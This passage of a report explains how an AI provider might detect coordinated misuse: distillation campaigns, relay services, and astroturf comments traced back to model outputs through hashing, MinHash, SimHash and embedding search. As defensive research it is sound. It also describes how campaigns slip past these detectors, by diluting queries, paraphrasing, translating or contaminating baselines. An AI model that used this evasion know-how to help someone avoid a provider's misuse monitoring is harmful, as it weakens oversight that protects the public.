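| No campaign | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Plain campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Diluted campaign | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign designed to be least detectable | 0% | 4% | 0% |
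| Legitimate model testing from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |

All three versions caught most plain campaigns, while monitors that judged accounts one at a time caught at most 1% of them in the development weeks. Only hollowing worked on diluted campaigns, catching 50 to 57% of them in repeated runs, 89% with a different embedding model, and 96% when Khilar monitored all active accounts instead of smaller samples. The false alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from only 17 weeks, and only two or three of those had any false alarms.

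The last row shows that the detector can't distinguish distillation from a customer testing a model on a standard set of maths questions. Khilar had expected it to recognise machine-generated training data, but on the development weeks it caught campaigns of human-written maths questions even more often. It detects a group of accounts moving together into a subject that ordinary users rarely ask about. A broad mix of general instructions set off the basic version only 1% of the time. The tram firm's accounts would have the necessary focus, but so would the accounts of residents asking for help with letters about the tram.

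When the basic version raised an alarm on the development weeks, 94 to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. It flagged only 12 to 31% of the campaign's accounts, so an investigator would get a reliable starting point but would still have to find most of the accounts.

Khilar also measured how much less a model learns from a campaign that avoids detection. A small model that could barely do school maths gained 10.4 percentage points after training on 3,000 answers from a plain campaign. The best result from any campaign that escaped every detector was 4.4 points, or 42% as much. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one small model and 400 test problems. It also applies only to someone copying a model's abilities. The tram firm only needs usable comments, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would lose anything by making its queries look more ordinary.

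### A small campaign among many accounts

The planted accounts made up 14 to 50% of the accounts under observation. On a real service with 100,000 accounts, a campaign of 50 would make up 0.05%. To test lower shares, Khilar kept the campaign the same size and added more ordinary accounts, pooled from different weeks of the year. Khilar set the thresholds in this table using the test data, so they are more accurate than a provider could achieve.

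| Accounts in total | Campaign's share | Basic detector caught the campaign | Campaign's score passed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

For the last column, Khilar told the software which accounts belonged to the campaign and scored exactly that group. The group still stood out at every size, but the detector had stopped finding it because ordinary groups produced stronger patterns in the table of pairs. The multi-group version found 93 to 100% of plain campaigns in populations of up to 10,000 accounts, again with thresholds set in hindsight. With thresholds that a provider could have set in advance, its lowest false alarm rate was 5%.

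At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both kept false alarms near the target and caught campaigns reliably. A provider therefore can't expect to run this method over all its customers and get back a list of campaigns.

The method is much more useful when the provider already knows some of a campaign's accounts. Starting with 30% of them, Khilar added the 50 accounts whose deviations were most similar to theirs. This recovered 96 to 100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. Technical traces such as a shared payment token could identify the starting accounts.

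These conditions were favourable too, because Khilar set the thresholds in hindsight and told the software how large the campaign was. If 15 of the campaign's 50 accounts are already known, only 35 remain to be found, so at least 15 of the 50 added accounts must be outside the campaign. An investigator would need other evidence before banning any of the added accounts.

The data limit how far the results apply to a commercial provider. WildChat contains consumer chats, while many large campaigns use the API, where companies' software sends repetitive requests all day, so benign coordination could be much higher there. Several people can also share a network address and appear as one account, or one person can use several addresses and appear as several accounts. Khilar left out accounts with few queries, but a patient operator might use such accounts. The planted accounts that sent real users'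 prompts drew them from a shared pool, so they were less consistent than real people, which may have made them easier or harder to detect.

### Testing a whole window of traffic

A simpler approach ignores accounts altogether. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, took a window of 1,500 incoming queries and tested whether their embeddings were distributed like those of past queries. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, combines three averages:

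$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k}(\text{new},\text{new})+\overline{k}(\text{past},\text{past})-2\,\overline{k}(\text{new},\text{past})$$

Each $\overline{k}$ is the average similarity between pairs of queries. If both sets come from the same mix of subjects, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to 0. If the new queries resemble each other more than they resemble past ones, the result rises. For example, with averages of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.25, the result is 0.5 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.3.

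Across fourteen combinations of attack and normal queries, the test flagged only 0.3% of ordinary windows and caught every window made up entirely of attack queries. It caught 93.7% of windows with 10% attack queries and 59% of those with 5%, or 75 queries out of 1,500. In a separate trial on five of the combinations, again with 5% attack queries, the detection rate fell from 74.4% for windows of 1,500 queries to 1.2% for windows of 100.

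Khilar ran the same kind of test on WildChat and got worse results. It raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks, against a target of 1%, and detected 60% of plain maths campaigns. A likely reason is that Liu and colleagues split each set of normal queries in two, using one part to set the threshold and the other for testing, so both parts had the same mix of subjects. Khilar tested on later weeks, when people had started asking about different things. Most of the normal queries in the June study also came from standard datasets, such as film reviews and news articles, which vary less than real traffic.

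Even a correct alarm shows only that something unusual is present among 1,500 queries. It doesn't link any accounts, so the provider would still have to work out who sent the unusual ones.

Both methods depend on a history free of campaign traffic. When 5% of Liu and colleagues' reference queries came from an attack, the test flagged 62.7% of ordinary windows and almost none of the windows with a 5% attack share, because the attack had become part of the baseline. In Khilar's test on the untouched weeks, hollowed detection of plain campaigns fell from 98% to 32% when the calibration weeks already contained campaign traffic, and the multi-group version caught none. A long history doesn't solve this, because the threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, and contaminated scores can set it once they make up more than 1% of the history. Khilar recommends keeping an older, frozen copy of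 the reference data alongside the current one and checking how the thresholds drift.

### Recognising the person who writes the prompts

Khilar's embeddings mainly capture subject matter, and Khilar didn't test writing style. If one employee types the prompts for all forty of the tram firm's accounts, her writing habits might link the accounts even when the subjects vary.

*PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) looked for such habits in 20,680 WildChat prompts from 1,034 users. Its best system picked the right user for 64% of test prompts, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The prompts' word choice worked better than embeddings of their meaning, at 63% compared with 52%. This makes sense because embeddings place different wordings of the same idea close together, which removes some of what distinguishes one writer from another. When software paraphrased the prompts, accuracy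 fell from 64% to 43%.

Those figures come from tests in which the writer was always one of the known users. A provider comparing two accounts can't assume that, and results were much weaker when Patel and colleagues included strangers. At the threshold where both errors were equally common, their best method wrongly accepted 38% of strangers and wrongly rejected 38% of true matches. Some of the successful matches may also reflect recurring subjects or repeated prompts instead of personal style, since the study's filters didn't remove duplicates.

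In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tried to match whole conversations with no account information to users whose earlier conversations were on record. They removed duplicates, along with similar prompts that appeared under several identities and mostly came from bots. When they allowed false matches for 10% of users who weren't on record, they correctly matched at least one conversation for up to about 10% of WildChat users and 50 to 75% of programmers using coding assistants. Programmers often return to the same project, which probably makes them easier to recognise, even though the researchers removed file paths and repository names.

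Falsely matching one stranger in ten would be far too high an error rate for a provider to act on. The researchers also counted a user as identified if a single conversation matched, so the figures don't show that the researchers could recover most of a person's activity.

Pham and colleagues also grouped conversations by author without any earlier records, which is closer to the provider's task. They scored the groups on how many conversations in each came from the same author and how much of each author's work ended up together. Their combined scores were 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines. Several tools that rewrote prompts to hide the author's identity barely reduced the rate of correct matches to known users. This seems to conflict with the drop that Patel and colleagues found, but Pham and colleagues' embeddings also capture what people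 write about, which rewriting leaves mostly intact.

I would treat similar writing across accounts as a reason to look for other evidence that they are linked. It could help a provider decide which new accounts to compare with those of a banned operator.

### Whether similar outputs reveal a shared system prompt

Accounts may also share a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. A provider that keeps its customers' prompts can compare them directly, but an outside investigator sees only the answers. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether answers alone can reveal that two services use the same instructions.

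They sent the same questions to an original service, one with a reworded copy of its system prompt, and one with an unrelated prompt from the same field. For each question, they averaged the embeddings of three answers from each service and measured whether the original's average was closer to the copy's than to the unrelated service's. They reported the results as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true match scores above a randomly chosen non-match, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

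The AUC averaged 0.876 when both services ran on the same model and 0.725 when they ran on different ones. More heavily reworded copies of the prompt remained easy to recognise, with AUCs of at least 0.889 on Claude. Changing the tone of the answers had a larger effect on a task with short answers, where it lowered the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547, but made almost no difference on another task.

Chen and colleagues describe their method as a way to check an existing suspicion. It would be hard to use for discovering a campaign, because the investigator has to choose the questions and put the same ones to both services. A provider's logs contain answers to whatever different customers asked, so differences between the questions could hide any effect of the instructions.

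False positives are another problem. The researchers propose asking 25 questions and declaring a match if more than half of the answers are closer to the original than the unrelated baseline is. This would catch over 99.9% of copies if the questions were independent. But for a service with unrelated instructions, they expect an average difference of about zero, so the test could wrongly declare a match. They also used only one unrelated prompt per task, and it asked for a different kind of work, whereas two customer-service bots from unrelated companies would be much more alike.

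### Why relays are the hardest case

A relay's requests come from real people, so its accounts can look like those of ordinary users without any attempt to imitate them. If their traffic is statistically the same as that of the provider's direct customers, Khilar's limit applies and no test on queries alone can reliably detect them. The Moonshot accounts that Anthropic described may be an example.

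Khilar didn't simulate a relay and calls doing so the most important remaining experiment. Real relays may differ from ordinary users in ways a provider could detect. One account might switch between several people's conversations, with abrupt changes of language, subject and writing style. Some relays also select which requests they forward. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek picked out users of certain coding tools and sent some of their requests to Claude. Such traffic would contain far more programming than consumer chat does, but it might still resemble traffic from the provider's other programming customers.

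A relay can also alter requests before forwarding them. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 through 20 relays and compared the results with the official services. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure and bill text) than the official services did. If those relays were adding the same long instructions to every request, the provider could use the added text to link their accounts. Wu and colleagues couldn't see what the relays forwarded, so the relays may instead have counted tokens differently without sending the provider any extra text.

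Even if the provider links a relay's accounts, the relay's customers may have nothing else in common. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 services that offer indirect access to well-known models and found that 187 academic papers had used these services.

Khilar suggests that a provider could learn more by slowing down a flagged group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether other accounts become busier then. Because the weeks are random, ordinary changes in traffic are unlikely to line up with them. In simulations, this method caught every campaign that moved its work to accounts outside the flagged group. It might therefore expose a relay that reroutes customers when some of its accounts slow down, even if their queries look ordinary.

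The test takes twelve weeks. A legitimate team that shares work between accounts would react in the same way as a coordinated campaign, and simulated teams of this kind triggered the test 82 to 98% of the time. Khilar also estimates that the provider would slow down about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detects.

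## Finding copied and lightly edited outputs

To link a comment on the newspaper's website to one of the tram firm's accounts, the provider has to compare the comment with the outputs in its records. The methods that need the least computation compare wording, not meaning. Search engines have long used them to remove repeated web pages, and AI companies now use them to remove repeated text from training data. They differ in how much a text can be edited before they fail to match it to the original.

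### Exact copies

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, changing a single letter gives a completely different code. The provider can store one code per output and check with a single lookup whether a comment is an exact copy.

An extra space would break the match, so the software first normalises the text by removing differences that don't matter. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, suggested ignoring punctuation, formatting and capital letters. Social media posts need more cleaning, so *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* also removed emoji, links, user names, all spaces and the invisible characters picked up when copying from web pages. The most common wording then accounted for 65.6 million posts, only 2,327 of which had matched exactly before.

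Normalising in this way doesn't help once someone changes a word. If the firm's employee turns "this town" into "our town", the code no longer matches.

### Overlapping sequences

To tolerate small changes, software can cut each text into overlapping sequences, which Broder calls shingles. The three-word sequences in "the tram will cost" are "the tram will" and "tram will cost". The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct sequences they share, divided by the number that appear in either:

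$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The model's tram sentence was "The tram will cost this town forty million, and no shop on Harbour Street will gain a single customer from it." The lightly edited copy was "The tram will cost our town 40 million and no shop on Harbour St will gain a single customer." The original has 19 three-word sequences and the copy has 17. They share 9 of the 27 distinct sequences, so their similarity is 9/27, or 0.33.

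The result depends heavily on sequence length. The table also includes the paraphrase, "Harbour Street's traders get nothing out of a tram that sets us all back forty million."

| Sequences compared | Original and light edit | Original and paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Five characters | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Three words | 0.33 | 0 |
| Five words | 0.10 | 0 |

The light edit scores only 0.10 on five-word sequences because one changed word changes every sequence that contains it. Three changed words and a missing ending leave just 3 of the original's 17 sequences intact. If the software's normalising also turned "40" into "forty" and "St" into "Street", the similarity would rise to 0.45.

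Jaccard similarity also drops when someone pastes a comment into a longer text. A 200-word letter that contains the model's sentence unchanged has 196 five-word sequences, only 17 of which come from that sentence, so the similarity is 0.09. Broder's measure for this case is containment, the share of the shorter text's sequences that appear in the longer one, which here is 100%. AI developers use containment to find test questions in training documents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing any document that contained at least 30% of a test item's 13-token sequences.

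### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

Comparing every pair of texts in a large collection takes too long. Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman (2014), in the textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items*, note that a million documents make half a trillion pairs, which would take almost six days to compare at a microsecond each. Two techniques reduce the work.

MinHash, which Broder introduced, replaces a text's set of sequences with a short list of numbers. To get each number, the software hashes every sequence in the text and keeps only the smallest result. The two tram comments contain 27 distinct three-word sequences between them, and each is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The comments get the same number only if that sequence is one of the 9 they share, so the chance of a match is 9/27, which is their Jaccard similarity. The software repeats this with, say, 100 hash functions, and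 the share of the 100 numbers that match estimates the similarity of the two texts. The standard error is at most 0.05 with 100 functions, by the formula in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026).

Locality-sensitive hashing then finds similar texts without comparing every pair. The software divides the 100 numbers into 20 bands of 5 and puts texts with the same five numbers in a band into the same bucket. Two texts become a candidate pair if they share a bucket in at least one band. If their similarity is $s$, they agree on all $r$ numbers in a given band with probability $s^r$, and they fail to do so in all $b$ bands with probability $(1-s^r)^b$. The chance that they become a candidate pair is therefore:

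$$P=1-(1-s^r)^b$$

With $r=5$ and $b=20$, two texts with a similarity of 0.8 agree on a given band 32.8% of the time. They disagree on all 20 bands 0.04% of the time, so the method catches 99.96% of such pairs. It catches about 5% of pairs with a similarity of 0.3. The last column shows the settings from *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which uses 14 bands of 8 to clean training data.

| Similarity | Caught with 20 bands of 5 | Caught with 14 bands of 8 |
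|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.3 | 4.7% | 0.09% |
| 0.4 | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 92% |

Longer bands produce fewer false candidates but miss more edited copies. Someone cleaning training data can accept missing some, but a provider tracing a campaign would probably prefer to check more candidates. The Beam developers check their candidates with an edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other.

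A provider's archive also grows every day, so the provider needs to compare new texts with old ones without repeating earlier comparisons. *PUFFER* (2026) describes a system that stores a 64-bit key for each band of each earlier document and looks up new documents in that index. Even with a trillion stored keys per band, a new document has less than a one in a million chance of matching one only because two different bands produced the same key. *FOLD* (2026) replaces the buckets with a graph that links similar documents, so a search can move quickly towards the closest ones.

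### SimHash

SimHash, a technique from Charikar's *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, reduces a whole text to one fingerprint, often 64 bits long. The software hashes each word to a string of bits. At each position, a word with a 1 adds to that position's total and a word with a 0 subtracts from it. The fingerprint has a 1 wherever the total is positive and a 0 elsewhere.

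Suppose the hashes have four bits, and "tram" gives 1011, "cost" gives 0010 and "million" gives 1110. The totals are +1, −1, +3 and −1, so the fingerprint is 1010. If someone replaces "million" with "fortune", which gives 0100, the first total falls to −1 and the third to +1, so the fingerprint becomes 0010. The hashes for "million" and "fortune" differ in two bits, but the fingerprint changes in only one, because "tram" and "cost" both have a 1 in the third position, which keeps that total positive.

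*Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, 2007) tested SimHash on 8 billion web pages. It counted two pages as near duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most 3 of 64 bits. This rule had a precision of around 75% and found around 75% of the near duplicates. One of the paper's designs speeds up the search by splitting each fingerprint into four blocks of 16 bits. Three differing bits can affect at most three blocks, so at least one block must match exactly, and the software can look up that block.

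A three-bit limit is strict for a short comment. If every word counts equally, two texts whose fingerprints differ in 3 bits have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The lightly edited tram comment has a similarity of 0.82 with the original, so their fingerprints would differ in about 12 bits. SimHash works better on long pages, where a few changed words have little effect on the totals.

The evidence is mixed on whether MinHash or SimHash is more accurate. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) cites research in which MinHash generally outperformed SimHash, though SimHash needs much less storage. *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages* (Henzinger, 2006) compared SimHash with a shingle method on 1.6 billion pages, tuning them to find roughly the same number of correct pairs. SimHash's precision was 50% and the shingle method's was 38%. The shingle method compressed each page's shingles into only six numbers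 and required two to match, so the result may not hold for the banded MinHash that developers use today. Combining the two methods raised precision to 79% but lost about a fifth of the correct pairs.

### Why rewording defeats these methods

Suppose one of the firm's employees rewords a long comment so that each word has an 80% chance of surviving. A five-word sequence survives only if all five words do, which happens $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of the time. If both versions have $n$ sequences, they share $0.328n$, and the number of distinct sequences is $2n-0.328n$. The similarity is therefore:

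$$J=\frac{0.328}{2-0.328}\approx 0.20$$

With 20 bands of 5, a comment that keeps 80% of its words has about a 0.6% chance of a match, so the provider would miss nearly all such comments. The chance rises to 23% when 90% of the words survive and 88% when 95% do.

This calculation assumes that each word changes independently of the others and that one new word replaces each changed word, so length and order stay the same. It also assumes that no sequence appears twice and no new wording recreates an old sequence. It treats every comment as having the average similarity, but some will keep more of their sequences and match anyway.

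The assumption of independence matters most. People often rewrite one sentence and leave the next alone. A 100-word comment has 96 five-word sequences, and if the employee replaces 20 consecutive words in the middle, 72 of them survive. The similarity is 72/120, or 0.6, and the chance of a match is 80%. The same number of changed words can therefore leave a comment easy or almost impossible to find, depending on where the changes fall.

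Looser settings recover some of the losses. Dividing the same 100 numbers into 50 bands of 2 would catch about 86% of comments in which a random four out of five words are unchanged, but it would also give the provider many more false candidates. Two unrelated 40-word comments that share one eight-word council slogan have a similarity of only 0.06, yet they would match about 16% of the time.

The tram paraphrase shares no five-word sequences with the original, so comparing those sequences can't find it at any setting. *INFUSER* (2026) describes its check, which looks for 13-word sequences and a similarity of at least 0.8, as deliberately insensitive to paraphrase. *DecomposeRL* (2026) found that MinHash missed paraphrased claims and added a second pass that compares embeddings.

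### Choosing what to compare

Sequences need to be long enough that unrelated texts don't look similar, but short enough that edited copies still do. *Finding Similar Items* recommends a length at which any given sequence is unlikely to appear in any given text, and suggests five characters for emails and nine for long documents. The 13-word sequences that suit training data are far too long for comments. The model's 21-word sentence contains only nine of them, and changing any one of its middle five words alters all nine.

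An exact match between very short posts is almost no evidence of copying, because hundreds of residents might independently write "No to the tram". A provider can set a minimum length for matching, or count how many different short posts two accounts have in common.

Boilerplate, standard text that appears in many documents, produces many false matches. In Henzinger's test, the shingle method's precision was 86% for pages on different sites but only 34% for pages on the same site, which often shared a template and differed only in the main item. A provider will have the same problem with emails that share a legal disclaimer. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues ignored any sequence that appeared in more than 1,000 documents. That rule could discard useful evidence here, because the firm's own slogan might appear in a few thousand comments. Counting accounts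 instead of texts would reduce this risk, because forty accounts are too few to make a phrase common among millions of customers.

Quotations are harder to filter because they may be recent and local. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists announcements and quoted text among the usual sources of repetition. Residents on both sides will quote the council's leaflet, and some will paste their own letters into the model for proofreading. An output can then closely match a published letter because the customer wrote nearly all of it. The provider should compare the output with its prompt to identify such cases before treating a match as evidence that the model wrote the text.

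Translation removes almost all shared wording. The Spanish version of the tram comment keeps only "Harbour Street". Translating everything into one language before hashing would help only a little, because a translator rarely reproduces the original word for word. Investigators therefore need to search for translated comments by meaning.

The provider also has to choose whether to compare prompts or outputs. A model usually words its answer differently each time, so a single prompt template can produce hundreds of comments that share few sequences of words. Prompts are therefore often better for linking accounts to each other, but linking a published comment to an account requires comparing outputs, because the prompt isn't public.

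Ordinary users repeat prompts too. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports duplicate rates of 5.81% with exact matching and 31.32% with MinHash (three-word sequences, threshold of 0.9) on 13,197 WildChat prompts. These prompts came from a general collection of chats, so most of the repetition probably had nothing to do with a campaign. As with any other shared trace, investigators need to check how many unrelated accounts have also used a shared prompt.

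### Where cheap matching still works

Many operators don't reword anything. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* found coordinated accounts with little more than normalising text and counting repeats. It looked for wordings that more than three accounts had posted and that at least one account had posted more than three times. It counted an account as coordinated if such wordings made up at least half of its posts. Over one month, this rule flagged 63.0% of the accounts posting mainly in Chinese and 10.7% of those posting in Japanese. The Japanese figure is too high to justify banning accounts on this rule alone, though it isn't a false positive rate, because some of those accounts may also have been spam.

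Timing strengthens the evidence when accounts post in batches. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes accounts that posted identical content promoting one candidate within five-minute intervals. Software can find these batches by grouping posts that have the same hash and similar posting times. This would also flag newspapers that publish the same agency report simultaneously, so an investigator still has to check who is posting.

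Searching for a distinctive phrase can also find a comment after someone has rewritten the rest of it. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searched a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens for exact phrases, taking no more than 0.34 milliseconds for 95% of searches. It can also allow substituted, inserted or missing words, which raises that time to 278 milliseconds. The compressed index takes up 21.6 terabytes.

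Simple matching also reduces the work left for methods that need more computation. *CuratorKIT* (2026) offers exact hashes, MinHash and embeddings in a single tool. If the software merges identical texts first, it needs only one embedding for each wording. In the study of Chinese-language accounts, merging reduced about 516 million posts to 14.5 million distinct texts. The provider should keep texts that don't match at this stage, because any paraphrases will be among them.

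## Finding paraphrased outputs by meaning

The paraphrase "Harbour Street's traders get nothing out of a tram that sets us all back forty million" shares no three-word sequence with the sentence the model wrote. A provider that kept the model's sentence can still find it through retrieval matching, because both sentences make the same complaint about the same street and the same sum. The search can compare sentences by the words they share in any order, by embeddings, or by both.

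### How the search works

The provider stores every output and builds an index of the archive. In the version that uses embeddings, each output has an embedding $\mathbf{y}_i$ and the comment under investigation has an embedding $\mathbf{y}'$. The software computes the cosine similarity between the comment and all $N$ stored outputs and keeps the highest:

$$\text{score}=\max_{i\in\{1,\dots,N\}}\frac{\mathbf{y}'\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}{\|\mathbf{y}'\|\,\|\mathbf{y}_i\|}$$

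If the score is above a threshold, the software reports a match. An unaltered output always scores 1. Suppose the comment is the tram paraphrase, with the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the archive holds three outputs:

| Stored output | Embedding | Similarity to the comment |
|---|---|---|
| The tram firm's sentence about Harbour Street | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 |
| A pensioner's letter about tram fares | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.87 |
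| A report on the football club | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 |

The score is 0.96, so a threshold of 0.9 gives a correct match. If the firm had used another company's model, the first row would be missing and the score would be 0.87. With a threshold of 0.9, the search would then correctly return no match, but with a threshold of 0.85 it would wrongly identify the pensioner. To choose the threshold, the provider can run the search on texts that people wrote without the model and see how high they score. If only 1% of these texts pass the threshold, the false positive rate is 1%.

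A word index instead compares texts by the words they share. It usually scores them with BM25, a long-established search engine formula that adds up the weights of the shared words and gives rare words more weight. A word's weight is roughly $\ln(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of stored outputs and $n$ is the number that contain the word. In an archive of 15 million outputs, a word found in 1.5 million of them adds about 2.3 to the score, while "tram", if only 1,500 contain it, adds about 9.2. BM25 also adjusts for repeated words and text length.

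BM25 scores have no fixed maximum, so a provider needs another scale for the threshold. One option is to score the best result by dividing twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in both texts. The tram sentence has 21 words and its paraphrase has 16. They share five, if "Street's" counts as a different word from "Street", so the score is 10/37, or 0.27.

### The first test

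The idea comes from Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They tested it on three language models that are now obsolete: GPT-2 XL, OPT-13B and a version of GPT-3.5. Each model wrote long answers to questions, cut to 300 tokens, and a separate model paraphrased them. The researchers set every detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human answers to the same questions. These are the shares of GPT-2's answers that each detector caught:

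| Detector | Original | Reworded | Reworded and reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with a word index | 100% | 99.2% | 97.8% |
| Retrieval with embeddings | 100% | 95.6% | 87.7% |
| Watermark | 100% | 71.1% | 55.8% |
| OpenAI's text classifier | 59.2% | 31.3% | 32.7% |
| DetectGPT, a statistical test | 74.9% | 15.8% | 7.6% |

Retrieval did well because the archive contained the original of every paraphrase. The other detectors did not use the archive. The comparison also covers only one early watermark, at one text length. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a paraphrase that keeps even a slight trace of a watermark becomes detectable again given enough text.

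Some of the paraphrases had drifted from the meaning of the originals. Three English teachers and editors compared 60 of them with their sources, though none from the reordered set. In 70% of their ratings of the most heavily reworded ones, they judged the meaning to be nearly or approximately the same. In most of the rest, they judged it only somewhat equivalent.

For a larger test, Krishna and colleagues used 15 million outputs from a model trained to continue books and another 15 million from one trained on Wikipedia articles. They paraphrased 2,000 outputs and searched for them with the word index, again allowing 1% false positives. As each archive grew from one million outputs to 15 million, the share of paraphrased text that the search found fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for the book text and from 90.0% to 80.4% for the Wikipedia-style text.

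A larger archive makes false matches more likely. In a search by embeddings, new outputs can't lower a paraphrase's score, because its original is still there. But each new output is one more thing that an innocent text might happen to resemble, so the threshold has to rise. If a single comparison produces a false match with probability $p$, and comparisons are independent, a search of $N$ outputs produces at least one with probability:

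$$P(\text{false match})=1-(1-p)^N$$

To keep this at 1% with 15 million outputs, $p$ must be about one in 1.5 billion. With two billion outputs, it must be about one in 200 billion. Real comparisons aren't independent, since an archive may hold many outputs on one subject, but a larger archive still requires a smaller $p$.

Krishna and colleagues are optimistic about larger archives and point to the small drop for book text. The Wikipedia result is more concerning, because the share of paraphrases found fell by 9.6 percentage points when the archive grew fifteenfold. If each of the next two fifteenfold increases had the same effect, the search would find about 61% of paraphrases in an archive of 3.4 billion outputs. This is a rough projection from a narrow range of archive sizes, and a better search method might avoid some of the loss.

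Query length matters even more. With two million stored outputs, the word index found fewer than 25% of paraphrases when the query was 20 tokens long. The detection rate rose quickly with longer queries and began to level off at 50 tokens. The model's tram sentence has 21 words, so a provider searching for its paraphrase would be near the short end of that range, where detection is worst. *DebugLM* (2026), which traces answers to a model's training data instead of to stored outputs, also found BM25 unreliable on short texts, and on one dataset BM25 traced none of them correctly.

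Repeated paraphrasing lowers detection further, although *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) notes that it is unclear how much of the original meaning survives.

### What the test did not measure

Krishna and colleagues counted a success whenever the best score passed the threshold, regardless of which stored output produced it. The 97.8% is therefore the share of paraphrases that the search identified as the model's work, and it could include some that were matched to the wrong output. In a provider's archive, that output may belong to a different customer.

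The test also included few outputs on the same subject that could be mistaken for one another. The closest it came was an archive that pooled all three models' answers to the same questions. With only three answers to each question, detection of the most heavily paraphrased GPT-2 answers fell from 87.7% to 75.4% with embeddings and from 97.8% to 95.2% with the word index. During a local dispute about a tram, hundreds of customers might ask for a letter opposing it, and unrelated users can receive very similar letters.

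In the embedding model's calibration, human paraphrases of the same passage had an average similarity of 0.76, while random paragraphs from the same book averaged 0.09. Two letters opposing the same tram line would probably fall between those figures, where a threshold is hardest to set.

All the paraphrases were in English, so the test doesn't show how well embeddings would match a translated comment to its original.

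The archive was also small by a provider's standards. Krishna and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic in 2023 at about two billion visits a month. At one output per visit, ChatGPT would have produced as many outputs as the archive's 15 million in less than six hours.

Text that the model has memorised also causes false positives. If a customer once asked for the Gettysburg Address, the archive contains it, and any text that quotes it will match. The researchers suggest also searching the model's training data, because a text that appears in both the archive and the training data probably came from a human author.

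### Tracing AI-written papers to their sources

PAN, a long-running series of shared tests for text analysis, set a harder retrieval problem in 2026. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes 200 fake scientific papers that four language models assembled, each from two to four real ones. Competing teams had to find the real papers in a collection of 100,000. The AI text is the query and human writing fills the archive, the reverse of a provider's search, but finding the origin of a heavily reworded text is much the same task in both cases.

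The models merged the papers one after another, so the last paper usually influenced the output most. The main score, nDCG@10, is calculated from the first ten results. It is 1 when all the true sources are at the top, in order of how much they contributed. Recall is the share of true sources found at all.

| System | nDCG@10 | Recall in the top 10 | Recall in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team JLP, words and embeddings | 0.799 | 85.4% | 96.3% |
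| Team ENGsTF, words, embeddings and a second ranking model | 0.642 | 67.1% | 84.0% |
| Team FosuAI, words only, by paragraph | 0.626 | 63.0% | not submitted |
| Organisers' BM25 | 0.553 | 57.7% | 78.2% |
| Organisers' embeddings | 0.391 | 44.5% | 72.6% |
| Organisers' matching of numbers | 0.184 | 17.0% | 22.0% |

The best system almost always put at least one true source at or near the top. On papers with three sources, most of the others often found the one the model had read last but missed the first two. No system could trace one of the fake papers. The organisers read it and found no obvious connection to its supposed sources, so the model had apparently made it up.

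Greiner-Petter and colleagues' task might be easier than detecting real plagiarism. From 898 usable papers, they used other language models to help choose 200 that still contained recoverable traces. They also built a second, unfiltered set of 543 papers, each written from three sources in a single step. On that set, the average of one divided by the rank of the first true source fell from 0.935 to 0.774 for FosuAI and from 0.832 to 0.570 for plain BM25. The organisers couldn't test JLP's winning system on the second set because JLP hadn't submitted its code.

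The test's largest gap for tracing a campaign is its lack of innocent texts. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) announced that the task would include authentic documents with no source in the collection, which systems would have to identify, but every document in the final test was plagiarised. The scores therefore measure how well a system ranks candidates when a source is certain to exist, and they don't include a false positive rate. A provider with a comment from a newspaper's website usually doesn't know whether its model wrote it.

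### Separating copying from a shared subject

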